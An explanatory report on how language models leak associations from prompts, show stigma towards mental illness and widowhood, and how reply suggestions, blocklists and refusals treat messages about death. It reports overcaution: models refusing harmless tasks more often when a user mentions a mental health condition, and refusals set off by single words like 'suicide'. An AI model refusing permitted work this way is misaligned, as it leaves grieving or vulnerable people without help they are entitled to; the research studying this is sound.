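In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) expected small models to leak less because they can learn fewer associations. Smilga tested four Qwen2.5 models on the original 109 prompts and on 720 new ones about colours. The table lists each model's Leak-Rates in per cent and its size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

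| Size | Original prompts, BERTScore | Original prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERTScore | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.3 | 77.5 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| 1.5 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| 7 | 74.8 | 80.6 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

The smallest model leaked least on the colour prompts, but leakage did not rise steadily with size among the larger models. On the original prompts, the 3-billion-parameter model had the highest score by one measure and the lowest by the other. Smilga traced most of the 3-billion-parameter model's high scores to repetition. After a mention of a cake with "tangerine orange" icing, for example, it made the candles tangerine orange too.

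Other studies disagree about how model size affects leakage. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) found that emotional wording in a prompt carried over into unrelated output less in larger models. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) found the reverse in stories, where Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion leaked heavily. The three studies used different models, tasks and measures, so none of them settles whether larger models will leak less.

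Holtzman and West also tested much more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second model, usually another copy of the first, then had to pick which of two stories went with a given word. No story contained its secret word, but for five of the seven models the guesser was right 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With "lighthouse" as the secret word, Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

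Stronger instructions did not remove the word's influence. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid every theme connected with the word, most wrote stories so unlike it that the guesser picked the wrong story more often than chance. Opus 4.6, told to hide "patience", wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) also reports that instructions to avoid a concept removed nearly all direct mentions of it, but the output was still closer to it in meaning than output from prompts without the concept.

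A bereaved person who tells a chatbot to leave a death out of a text may therefore get one that hints at it or is oddly cheerful. This extrapolates from words such as "violin" and "copper" to a very different kind of word. A "secret word" is also more conspicuous than a death mentioned in passing, so leakage may look stronger than it is in ordinary use.

### Illness, age and widowhood

Leakage is harmless when the mention of a blue pan leads a model to write about blueberry pancakes. It becomes a form of bias when the association involves a group of people, such as those with a mental illness, and affects how a system describes or treats them.

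Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, looked for such associations in language models and their training text. They had BERT fill the blank in sentences that began with phrases such as "a person with depression is". They then put each of BERT's words into the neutral sentence "A person is ..." and had a second program rate the result as positive or negative. BERT produced a larger share of negative words for most phrases that mentioned a disability than for phrases that didn't. A filter for abusive comments had a similar problem. It gave "I am a person with mental illness" a toxicity score of 0.62 out of 1, and "I am a tall person" a score of 0.03.

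Hutchinson and colleagues suspected that co-occurrence caused the bias, so they examined 4,889 online comments that mentioned mental illness. People had labelled 21% of these as toxic, compared with 8% in the whole collection. After balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, the researchers calculated which words appeared unusually often beside mentions of mental illness. Any score above 1.96 was statistically significant, and "treatment" scored 9.6, "homeless" 12.2 and "guns" 8.4. A model trained on such text will learn to connect mental illness with guns almost as readily as with treatment. This probably explains the biased output, although the researchers did not retrain a model on different text to prove it.

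Models newer than BERT have shown related associations. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) describes a test in which models read about fictional people and answered questions such as whether they would work closely with them. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers about people with alcohol dependence 43% of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model 79% of the time. Nearly all the models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia than towards depression. None showed stigma towards a comparison case with only "daily troubles".

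That last result changed when Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) had eight models explain their answers for *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, a study by the online therapy company BetterHelp. The man with daily troubles sometimes feels worried or a little sad, or sleeps badly, but gets on well with other people. In 42 answers about this case, Claude Opus 4.5 received 18 tags for stigmatising reasoning, while other models received between 40 and 58. The most common tag was for treating ordinary difficulties as symptoms of mental illness. The models did this more when the prompt told them to act as a therapist, as prompts in many mental health apps do.

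Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best result, also assigned the tags, so it was grading its own output. Its tags had a precision of 95% on a sample labelled by clinical experts, which makes a large bias in its own favour unlikely but does not exclude a small one. Bereavement was not among the conditions in the study, but a model that treats a little sadness as a symptom might well treat mourning as one, since grief often brings more sadness and worse sleep.

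The nearest evidence on widowhood comes from model-written fiction. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 594 stories by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and a Llama model on everyday subjects such as online banking and making friends. The prompts asked for a story for an older adult or a younger adult, or gave no age. The stories about older people often centred on loss. In one, a woman's husband had died and her friends had moved away. In another, a widower's house had come to look like "a vast, quiet museum". Younger characters helped the older ones in about 55% of these stories, while people of their own age helped them in 8%.

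Here the prompt mentioned age and the model added a dead husband. The study does not show what a model adds when the prompt mentions a dead husband. The association could also run in that direction, since two words can often appear together whichever comes first. Its strength may differ, though, because most widows in stories may well be old even though most older characters are not widows. A woman widowed at 34 who asks for help with a dating profile might then get one written for a retired grandmother, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

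*Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) adds that models writing about South Asian people praised marriage and stigmatised the unmarried, especially women. This finding does not show how models treat widowed people. No published study appears to have measured what current models associate with "widow", "bereaved" or "my husband died", so any claim about bias against bereaved users is an inference from findings about these related groups.

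### When leakage does harm

The argument that leakage harms people has three premises:

1. The association is undue, meaning that the word has no bearing on what the user asked for.
2. The association changes the output.
3. The change leaves someone worse off.

Whether an association is undue takes judgement. It is easy to agree that the link between yellow and school buses is undue. Widows, however, are older than other women on average, so a model that treats a widowed user as an older woman is using a real statistical pattern. The association is still undue if the user's age doesn't matter to the task, or if the user has given it and the model ignores it. The Leak-Rate cannot show whether an association is undue, because it compares a model's output with the same model's output on another prompt, not with what people would write, although the definition refers to natural text. People might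 also write "school bus driver" after a sentence about yellow, since readers expect neighbouring sentences to be connected.

The best-supported claim is that associations change the output. The researchers chose what to add in the paired prompts, and the outputs shifted in the expected direction across languages and many models.

There is much less evidence that the change disadvantages anyone. A wrong guess about a passer-by's gender harms nobody unless a system acts on it. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) comes closest to supporting the full argument. Yildirim gave models harmless multi-step tasks, preceded in some cases by a short description of the user. The description covered a job and hobbies, and one version ended with "I have a mental health condition," which had no bearing on the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the tasks without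 a description, 38.1% with the ordinary description and 46.0% with the added sentence. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 19.3%, 27.8% and 32.4%.

More than half of each increase in refusals came from the job and hobbies, and the extra sentence did not have a statistically reliable effect in every model. The tasks were also harmless versions of malicious ones, which probably made refusals more common than in everyday use. Yildirim suggests that the models, or safety systems around them, may have treated the sentence as a sign of vulnerability and become more cautious. The association would then come from an attempt to protect users, but a person refused help with a harmless task would still be worse off.

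Smilga raises an objection to calling leakage a fault, because associations keep a text coherent and varied. When the prompt mentioned a house of some colour and asked what a woman saw, the smallest Qwen model wrote "tree in the yard" for black, green, brown and orange. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote "ghostly figure" for the black house and "squirrel on the roof" for the brown one. Holtzman and West found something similar in short jokes, where leakage disappeared. Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of its 15 secret words. A model can avoid leakage by ignoring what the user wrote, but that would be a bad way for a chatbot to answer a message about a death.

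The objection shows that the Leak-Rate shouldn't be pushed down to 50% everywhere, but it doesn't justify leakage when all three premises hold. A ghost suits a story about a black house because the user left the plot open and the addition does no harm. But a widow who asks for a budget spreadsheet isn't inviting the model to make assumptions about her competence. Gonen and colleagues similarly describe leakage as neither good nor bad in itself, since its effect depends on the user and the setting.

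### A hypothetical cover letter

In an invented example, a woman writes to a chatbot: "Sorry if this is muddled, my husband died in March. Please write a cover letter for a job as an accounts manager. I have eight years of experience in logistics." She mentions the death to excuse her writing, not as material for the letter. The chatbot's draft includes the sentence "Having learned resilience through adversity, I am now looking for a supportive team and a fresh start."

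The death has no bearing on her qualifications, so its influence here would be undue. If she had asked the chatbot to explain why she stopped working in March, she would have wanted a sentence about the death. Leak-Rate would count both letters as leakage.

To test whether the death changes the letter, a researcher could replace the mention of it with "I moved house in March", keep everything else the same, and generate many letters from each version. The existing evidence is mixed. Holtzman and West found that a word leaked more when it was in the user's message than in a developer's background instructions. But they also found almost no leakage in five-paragraph essays, except from Llama 4, probably because a fixed structure, which cover letters also have, leaves less room for it.

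The draft's effect on her chances of an interview is harder to predict. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), five models compared job candidates with identical qualifications and favoured those who said they had no disability. Bereavement is not a disability, but a recruiter's software might react similarly to "adversity" and "a supportive team". However, *BiasLab* (2026) found that ten models leaned towards agreeing that candidates with a gap in employment perform as well as others. Agreeing with a general statement is easier than ranking real applicants fairly, though, and the BetterHelp study shows that an acceptable answer can rest on prejudiced reasoning. A human recruiter might even respond with sympathy. Researchers could test the effect by showing both sets of letters to recruiters who don't know about the death and comparing how many interviews each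 set earns.

Even if it led to just as many interviews, the letter would have hinted at her loss to a stranger without her agreement. She could ask the chatbot not to refer to the death, but might then get a letter full of phrases like "boundless energy". Leaving the death out of her request would be safer, unless the chatbot remembers it from an earlier conversation.

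## Suggested replies to messages about loss, and what blocking costs

A friend who opens the message "My husband died last night" on a phone may see suggested replies such as "Thanks!" or "Sounds good!", and in some apps a single tap sends one. Developers have mostly dealt with this risk by blocking certain words from suggestions or switching suggestions off for certain messages. Blocking prevents some painful errors, but it can also withhold help with words a mourner needs.

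### How Smart Reply picked its suggestions

Google launched Smart Reply in Inbox, an email app, in November 2015. Within a year it was helping with 10% of the replies sent from Inbox on phones. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) explains how the system worked.

The system chose every reply from a fixed set. Google built the set from the sentences that users sent most often, a few million of them. Software grouped these by intent, such as thanking or declining, and people checked whether the replies fitted their groups. The set was intended to exclude common but unsuitable replies, such as "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone".

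A neural network trained on real emails and their answers then scored the candidates. For an original message o and a reply r made up of the words r₁ to rₘ, it calculated

P(r | o) = P(r₁ | o) × P(r₂ | o, r₁) × … × P(rₘ | o, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

This is next-word prediction again, except that the prediction also depends on the message that the reply answers.

An early prototype of Google's email autoreply suggested "I love you" in response to almost any message. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) explains that "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are very common in email, so they were the safest guesses when a message gave few clues. According to The New Yorker's *Google’s New Autoreply Sounds Great!!!!* (2015), the Google employees who tested the system often wrote "I love you". The model also had no information about who was writing to whom, so it could suggest the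 same reply to a boss and to a sibling.

The engineers fixed this by dividing each reply's likelihood by a measure of how common the reply is in general. In its simplest form, the new score is

score(r) = P(r | o) / P(r)

The table applies this to the message "My father died last night", with invented numbers.

| Reply | P(r given the message) | P(r in general) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I love you | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.6 |
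| Sounds good | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.25 |
| I'm so sorry | 0.008 | 0.001 | 8 |

"I love you" ranks first and "I'm so sorry" last by likelihood alone, but after the division "I'm so sorry" ranks first by a wide margin. If the message came from a sister, "I love you" might be the best reply of the three, but the model doesn't have that information. The division helps only if the fixed set contains a suitable reply and the model has learned to connect it with the message.

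The three best replies often meant the same thing, so the software dropped any reply with the same intent as a higher-ranked one. The model also strongly favoured positive replies. Kannan and colleagues think this is because people agree more often than they refuse in emails, and tend to refuse indirectly. If the top two replies included a clear yes and none of the top three was a no, the software replaced the third with a no. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" the final suggestions were "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". Without these two rules, people clicked on suggestions about 7.5% less often.

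These rules correct a bias towards agreement, not a bias towards cheerfulness. Suppose a friend writes, "Dad died on Sunday. Can you come to the funeral on Friday?" The rules would ensure that the three suggested replies included both a yes and a no, but none of them would have to mention the death.

### The decision to suggest nothing

A separate network first decided whether to offer suggestions at all. It was meant to exclude newsletters, open-ended questions and "sensitive topics", and it let through about 11% of messages. Most messages therefore got no suggestions, and a user who saw none under news of a death would probably not have found this unusual. The user still had to type a reply, but most people would want to write to a grieving friend in their own words anyway.

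It is less clear how well the network detected sensitive topics. It was trained on whether people had answered a message, and only answers from phones counted as positive examples. People do answer news of a death, so these labels alone would not train the network to withhold suggestions. Kannan and colleagues also thought it could be useful to offer suggestions slightly too often, because an unused suggestion does little harm. That is reasonable for a meeting request, but "Sounds good!" under a message about a death can be upsetting even if nobody taps it.

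*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a faster successor that kept both the threshold for making suggestions and the forced mix of yes and no replies. Google later made the rule about sensitive topics more explicit. 9to5Google (2019) reported that Smart Reply, which Google offered to outside app developers that year, would make no suggestions in cases of "personal tragedy/hardship". According to the documentation on Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the model compares up to ten recent messages with a list of sensitive topics and suggests nothing if it finds a match. Google's *Generate smart replies with ML Kit on Android* also states that the feature makes suggestions only when there is no sensitive content.

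Such a check can miss messages about death and can also block useful suggestions. "We lost her this morning" might report a death, but it contains no word for death and could also be about a runaway dog. And if a match in any of the ten messages is enough, a death mentioned early in a conversation could switch off suggested replies to "What time should I pick you up?"

### What people object to in suggested replies

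Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) studied how suggested email replies go wrong in *I Can't Reply with That*. They began with records of more than 8.3 million suggestions shown to Microsoft Outlook users in North America. The suggestions shown were shorter and more positive than the full set of available replies, and the ones users clicked were slightly shorter and more positive still. Developers who judge suggestions by clicks may therefore make them even more cheerful. The records did not include the emails, so the researchers could not tell from them whether a cheerful reply suited the message.

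The researchers then interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company. One worried that the system would suggest "that's great news" in reply to an email with "news about someone dying", though nobody had recorded it doing so. Another described real suggestions from a messaging app as "sad for a happy thing, but happy for a sad thing". A third mentioned the suggestion "he could not make it", an ordinary phrase about attendance that sounded as if the man had died, though the conversation had nothing to do with death.

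For the main experiment, Robertson and colleagues wrote 132 short emails and paired each with an unsuitable reply. They took 84% of the replies from suggestions that a large email provider was using in April 2019, making small edits to about a third of those. The pairs covered seven kinds of problem, with 18 to 20 pairs for each.

Each pair had 12 versions, in which the email appeared to come from a coworker, supervisor, sibling, parent, friend or mentor, with or without a greeting and closing. Six people judged each version of the 132 pairs, which gave 9,504 ratings. The 259 judges were English speakers in North America, recruited online. They rated how appropriate, professional, polite, positive and sufficient each reply was, said whether they would send it unchanged, and could rewrite it.

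| Problem | What the email was about | Suggested reply | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonant | A doctor found the sender healthy | "That's too bad." | Lower |
| Impolite | The sender asks if you will be around | "No." | Lower |
| Confusing | The sender encloses documents you requested | "You are very special." | Lower |
| Unprofessional | The sender asks you to resend an email | "Yup." | Lower |
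| Too positive | The sender will forward attachments later | "You are fantastic!" | Higher |
| Assumes gender | The sender is going to the doctor | "Let me know what he says." | Higher |
| Tied to one culture | The sender suggests a coffee | "I am down for that." | Higher |

Judges considered the dissonant replies the least appropriate, worse even than the impolite ones. One called such a reply "tone deaf". The supposed sender made much less difference. Judges would have sent 35.6% of the replies unchanged to a supervisor and 39.6% to a parent. A greeting and closing had no significant effect on the ratings.

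Judges rewrote 70% of the replies and were about seven times as likely to add words as to remove them. They often added "sorry" to the dissonant and impolite replies. This is awkward for a feature meant to offer replies of a few words, because judges usually fixed a bad suggestion by making it longer.

The researchers selected the pairs because they were problematic, so the share that judges rejected does not show how often bad suggestions appear in real email. The emails covered topics such as personal health, accidents and emotions, but the researchers do not list death among them. They also collected no personal information about the judges, so the ratings cannot be read as the views of bereaved people. If a mismatch in tone was the worst fault in replies to everyday news, it is probably at least as bad in a reply to news of a death, though this goes beyond what the experiment found.

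Robertson and colleagues also distinguish the harm of seeing a bad suggestion from the harm of sending one. In email, clicking a suggestion usually creates a draft that the user can still edit. Many messaging apps send the reply on the first tap, so an accidental tap could send "That's great news" to a widow.

### Blocklists and the words a mourner needs

The simplest way to keep an offensive word out of a suggested reply is a blocklist, which acts on any match regardless of context. A blocklist can stop a swear word, but it can't stop "That's great news" as a reply to a message about a loss, because each word is harmless. Only a system that also examines the incoming message could detect that the reply is wrong.

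Blocklists can also hinder someone writing a condolence note. A man might type "I was so sorry to hear about your brother's suicde" and expect his phone to correct the last word. The Daily Beast (2013) tested which words the iPhone's spelling checker would not offer as corrections. The testers used a program that simulated a user choosing from the menu of corrections, and they counted a word as banned only if none of 14 misspellings produced the right correction. iDownloadBlog's *12 words your iPhone won’t auto-correct* includes "suicide" in its selection from the results, along with "murder" and "abortion".

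An earlier version of the iPhone software had completed "murder" and "abortion" correctly, which suggests that Apple deliberately withheld such words later. The test covered corrections of misspelled words, not completions of half-typed ones, and it cannot show what an iPhone does today.

Keyboards have good reason to be cautious with "suicide". If someone mistypes "suitcase" in a message to a bereaved parent, changing it to "suicide" does far more damage than leaving the error alone. But the man with the condolence note has typed all but one letter of "suicide", so there is very little doubt about what he means. The blocklist treats both cases alike. He can still write the word, but he gets no help with it when a spelling mistake would embarrass him.

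Google's Android keyboard also had a blocklist. Tom's Hardware's *Android Has 1,400 Words It Doesn't Want You to Type* reports that the keyboard would not complete "morphine", a word someone might well need when writing to relatives about a parent's last days. Salon's *"Lactation" and "uterus" among Android's bizarre list of banned words* (2013) adds several terms from women's health. A woman whose baby was stillborn may have to write about lactation, because her body can still produce milk. The list also contained "thud" and "geek", so not every entry had an obvious purpose. Users who knew about the filter could turn it off in the settings.

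Some offensive suggestions got past the filters. In 2018 the writer Cory Doctorow complained that Gboard, Google's keyboard, had nearly turned an innocent message to a babysitter into a sexual one. *Google Forced To Correct NSFW Glitch* (Spalding, 2018) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that with any filter for sensitive phrases "sometimes inappropriate suggestions make it through into the machine learning models". Google promised to remove such suggestions when it learned of them. This depends on someone seeing and reporting them, which a person in mourning may not feel like doing.

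### Gmail's rule against "him" and "her"

Developers may also block suggestions because a model has made a wrong association. In 2018 Google introduced Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that completes sentences as people type. *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019) reports that when a tester wrote about meeting an investor the following week, the model suggested "Did you want to meet him". When the meeting was with a nurse, it suggested "her". In response, Google removed every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun.

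Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’* reports that a team of about 15 people had tried several other solutions, but found none that was both free of bias and worth using. The ban on gendered pronouns affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have suggested something, and Google also applied it to Smart Reply. Google told Mashable that the rule was already in place when Smart Compose launched, although headlines gave the impression that users had lost an existing feature.

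The ban prevents wrong guesses about people whose gender the text does not reveal. Robertson and colleagues found some support for this aim. Judges generally gave high ratings to replies that assumed a gender, but they expressed concern about the assumption in more than 80 of their explanations for rewriting replies.

The ban also applies when the gender is clear from the sentence. After "My husband died in March and I still miss", the next word is very likely to be "him", but Smart Compose could not suggest it. Typing those three letters takes little effort. However, the 1% figure is an average over all suggestions, and people writing about someone they have lost use "him" and "her" constantly. The ban can therefore affect a few users in every other sentence, even though it hardly affects most users.

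The same Global News report mentions that Google had also banned "tragic events" from its predictions, but doesn't explain how Google defined the term. A broad definition would keep a keyboard from suggesting words about a disaster unprompted, but could also give survivors less help writing about it.

### A word list that removed whole pages

A blocklist has wider effects when developers use it to select training text, because the model then never learns from the text it removes. Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined this in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) for C4, a collection of web pages that Google used to train language models such as T5. C4's developers had removed every page that contained any word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

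The picture agency Shutterstock originally used the list to filter its search suggestions and recommendations, according to its *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. The company chose words by asking what it wouldn't want to suggest that people look at, and it admits that this is subjective. A page of medical advice may still need words that are unsuitable as search suggestions.

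The list reduced C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the pages that stayed, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics.

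They also measured which identities the removed pages mentioned unusually often. For each identity, they divided how often a mention and a removal occurred together by how often they would do so by chance, then took the logarithm. The ratio is much like the one that fixed Smart Reply. Mentions of sexual orientation scored highest. The researchers read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were not offensive or not sexual.

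The loss was also uneven across dialects. A program estimated which variety of English each page was written in. The list removed the following shares:

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

These figures describe pages, not authors, and they depend on a program that learned dialects from tweets. Some words on the list may also have led the program to label a page as African American English, which would exaggerate the difference. But the difference is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

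Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such text to work less well for the people whose writing is missing, though they did not train models to test this. They advise against using blocklists to build training collections from the web. They also point out that hateful text often contains no listed word, so a blocklist leaves some of it in.

The C4 list targets sexual and obscene language, so this is not evidence about words for death, but it does show what could happen if developers added "suicide" to such a list. They would remove pages that encourage suicide, but also memorial pages, advice for bereaved families and accounts by survivors. A model trained on less of this text might be worse at answering a message from someone whose brother had killed himself. The user could not correct this by changing a setting, unlike Android users with the keyboard filter.

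### Replies that a model writes from scratch

Newer features use large language models to write a new reply for each message. Willison (2024) reproduced Apple's instructions to its model for replying to email. The model had to combine the user's draft with answers to a few questions in a reply of no more than 50 words, without making up facts.

People can check a fixed set of replies, like Smart Reply's, before users see them. The main remaining risk is that the system suggests an acceptable reply to the wrong message. A generated reply can mention the friend's husband and offer to collect the children from school, which no stock phrase can do. But nobody can check it in advance, and it may include invented details, like the charitable foundation that ChatGPT made up for Brandon Hunter's obituary.

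Generated replies also change what the user does. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) recounts an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which whole-email suggestions made people faster but turned them into editors. With single-sentence suggestions, people felt more in control and wrote more original text. Speed matters little in a condolence message, and the recipient may care whether a friend wrote the words. One of Robertson and colleagues' interviewees said that a message too much like a template loses its feeling.

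These systems still block content, sometimes with an instruction instead of a list. AppleInsider quotes an Apple prompt that forbids content that is "in any way negative, sad or provocative". The prompt is for a feature that turns photos into short films, not for email replies. It would suit holiday pictures, but someone making a film for a funeral may not want all the sadness taken out.

In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer complains that the safety checks on Apple's model amount to censorship. A reply, apparently from Apple staff, apologises and says the company is working to reduce false positives. It also suggests a more permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news articles, where the sensitive words come from the source, not the model. Replying to a message about a death is similar, because the sender has already used the word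 "died" and a decent reply has to acknowledge the death.

The studies described here don't establish how well generated replies handle messages about loss. To find out, researchers could adapt Robertson and colleagues' method by writing pairs of messages that differ in one word, such as "My father retired last week" and "My father died last week", and asking bereaved people to rate the replies. They would also have to count how often each system offers no reply, because a system that blocks replies to every message containing "died" would otherwise have no bad replies to rate.

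## Refusals set off by a single word

A false refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request. Researchers also call it over-refusal or exaggerated safety. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "My brother died by suicide in May. Please help me thank his colleagues for the flowers," and it answers, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The person is asking for help with a thank-you note, and only the word "suicide" looks dangerous.

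A request for help with a condolence note may only mention suicide, while a question about why a coroner holds an inquest after a suicide is about the subject itself. A request for a suicide method seeks harmful help. A model should refuse to supply the method, but it should help with the note and explain the inquest, even though all three messages contain the word "suicide".

Some requests are harder to classify. A widow might ask whether the tablets her husband took would have caused him pain. She is asking about his death, but a detailed answer could tell another reader which drugs to take. A refusal may be a response to that risk, though perhaps a misjudged one, whereas writing the thank-you note poses no such risk.

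Studies also differ on what counts as a refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, count any reply in which the assistant says that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked, even if it then helps. They don't count warnings or an unannounced change of subject. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, also mark down partial refusals and overly cautious answers. If a chatbot answered the request for a thank-you note with only a helpline number, Zhang and colleagues would not count it as a refusal, but Kim and Kim would probably mark it down.

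### Earlier findings and test sets

The problem is older than chatbots. In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, described toxicity classifiers that penalised harmless comments for containing words for certain identities. The filter that rated "I am a person with mental illness" as toxic made the same kind of error.

When developers began training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, the error reappeared in the refusals. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common example, a programmer who asks how to "kill a Python process", which means to stop a running program.

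Two test sets are now standard. XSTest (2024), which Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand, has safe prompts containing words that look unsafe and contrast prompts that use similar words to ask for something harmful. OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, extends the idea to 80,000 prompts. It includes a hard set of 1,319 harmless prompts that look toxic and a set of 655 harmful ones. Both include harmful prompts because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

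These sets were designed to measure exaggerated caution in general, not how models treat people who write about loss. The prompts in OR-Bench's hard set are also deliberately difficult, so a model that refuses most of them may still refuse very few everyday requests.

### How much one word matters

Zhang and colleagues measured how far refusals depend on single words rather than on what the user is asking for. They tested eight open models, which anyone can download and inspect: five sizes of Qwen3.5, and one small model each from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. Each model answered each prompt ten times. The researchers use a model's "fear" of a word to mean the rise in refusals that the word causes, and the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

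The researchers' most useful experiment for everyday messages used harmless prompts that a model had refused. In each prompt, they replaced the word that pushed the model most towards refusal with a synonym that has no association with harm. In an invented example, "the infection that killed my husband" might become "the infection my husband died of". Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced a word that had little influence, refusals changed by at most 2 points.

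The true effect of wording is probably smaller than 28 points, because some of the edits changed the request as well as the wording. A language model wrote the synonyms, and two other models checked them, but no human did. One model rated 61% of the edited prompts as making the same request as the originals, and the other rated 79% that way. For edits to uninfluential words, the figures were 86% and 97%, so those edits preserved the request more often. Among the prompts that both models accepted, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points.

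### A direction towards refusal

To find out what such words have in common, Zhang and colleagues examined the models' internal numbers just before the reply begins. They took 24 words associated with harm and paired each with a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" with "garden" and "illegal" with "compass". They added each word in turn to the end of 96 prompts and calculated

D = (internal state with the harm word) − (internal state with the neutral word)

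Subtracting removes the effect of the prompt itself and of adding any word at all. They then split each difference into four parts:

D = μ + A + B + I

Here μ is the part that all prompts and words share, A depends on the prompt, B depends on the word, and I is what remains for each combination of prompt and word. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model they studied most closely, μ made up 30% of the total squared length, A 32%, B 15% and I 23%, so the shared part was twice as large as the part that depended on the word. For 21 of the 24 words, the average difference had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with μ, which means that harm words with different meanings move the model's state in much the same direction.

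This direction causally affects refusals. When the researchers added a multiple of μ to a model's internal state without changing the prompt, refusals rose by 4 to 39 points across the eight models. Adding random directions of the same size changed refusals by at most 2 points.

A model can still take account of context. "Kill" was the most influential word in both the safe prompts and the unsafe contrast prompts of XSTest, yet the prompts' positions along the direction put a random safe prompt and a random unsafe one in the right order at least 94% of the time. So the models mostly represent the difference between killing a program and killing a person, but a single word can still make them refuse a harmless prompt that they were already close to refusing.

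It is less clear how a single word has this effect. An earlier study by Chenyu Shi and colleagues traced false refusals to models' attention to harmful words. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B attended no more to a harm word than to its neutral partner. Most of the shift came from later processing steps that work on what the model has already read. They examined this in only one model, so others may work differently.

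### A score for 71,583 words

The direction also works as a ruler. Zhang and colleagues added each of 71,583 English words to the end of 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused, and measured how far the word moved the model towards refusal. In simplified form, a word's score is

score(w) = average over the prompts p of [(h(p + w) − h(p)) · u] / s

where h is the model's internal state, u is the shared direction scaled to a length of 1, and s is the standard deviation of the positions of OR-Bench's hard prompts along that direction. A score of 1 therefore means that the word moved the model by as much as hard prompts typically differ from their average. The scores ran from −3.82 to 1.05, and 70% of words scored below zero. The ranking was stable: two halves of the prompts gave rankings with a correlation of 0.95.

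The words with the highest scores are sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime. Ten such words, added to ordinary requests that the model almost never refused, led it to refuse between 26% and 58% of the time. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. That is understandable when a message ends in a stray obscenity, so this test is weaker evidence about normal messages than the tests with synonyms.

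The researchers then used each model's own scores to choose which word to replace in harmless prompts from the hard set. The table gives the refusal rate before the change and how far it fell, in percentage points.

| Model | Refusals before (%) | Fall after replacing the highest-scoring word | Fall after replacing an uninfluential word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.1 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.9 | 24.6 | 1.8 |
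| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.9 | 27.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.7 | 23.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.7 | 28.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 87.9 | 26.1 | 2.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.1 | 20.4 | 3.3 |

Even after the change, Qwen3.5-4B refused about 65% of the time. One word strongly affects refusals on these prompts, but the rest of the prompt usually matters more. The synonyms were also less close in meaning than in the earlier experiment. The two checking models accepted only 33% and 53% of the edited prompts as the same request. Among the prompts both accepted, refusals fell by 5 to 20 percentage points.

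The choice of synonym made little difference. A random harmless synonym lowered the refusal rate by 4 to 24 points, and choosing the one with the lowest score lowered it by only 2 to 8 more. People are also poor at guessing which words will reduce refusals. The researchers tried 24 words of their own choice, including some that suggested an educational or professional purpose, and no group of them worked. Adding "for educational purposes" to a question about a death may therefore not help a mourner get an answer.

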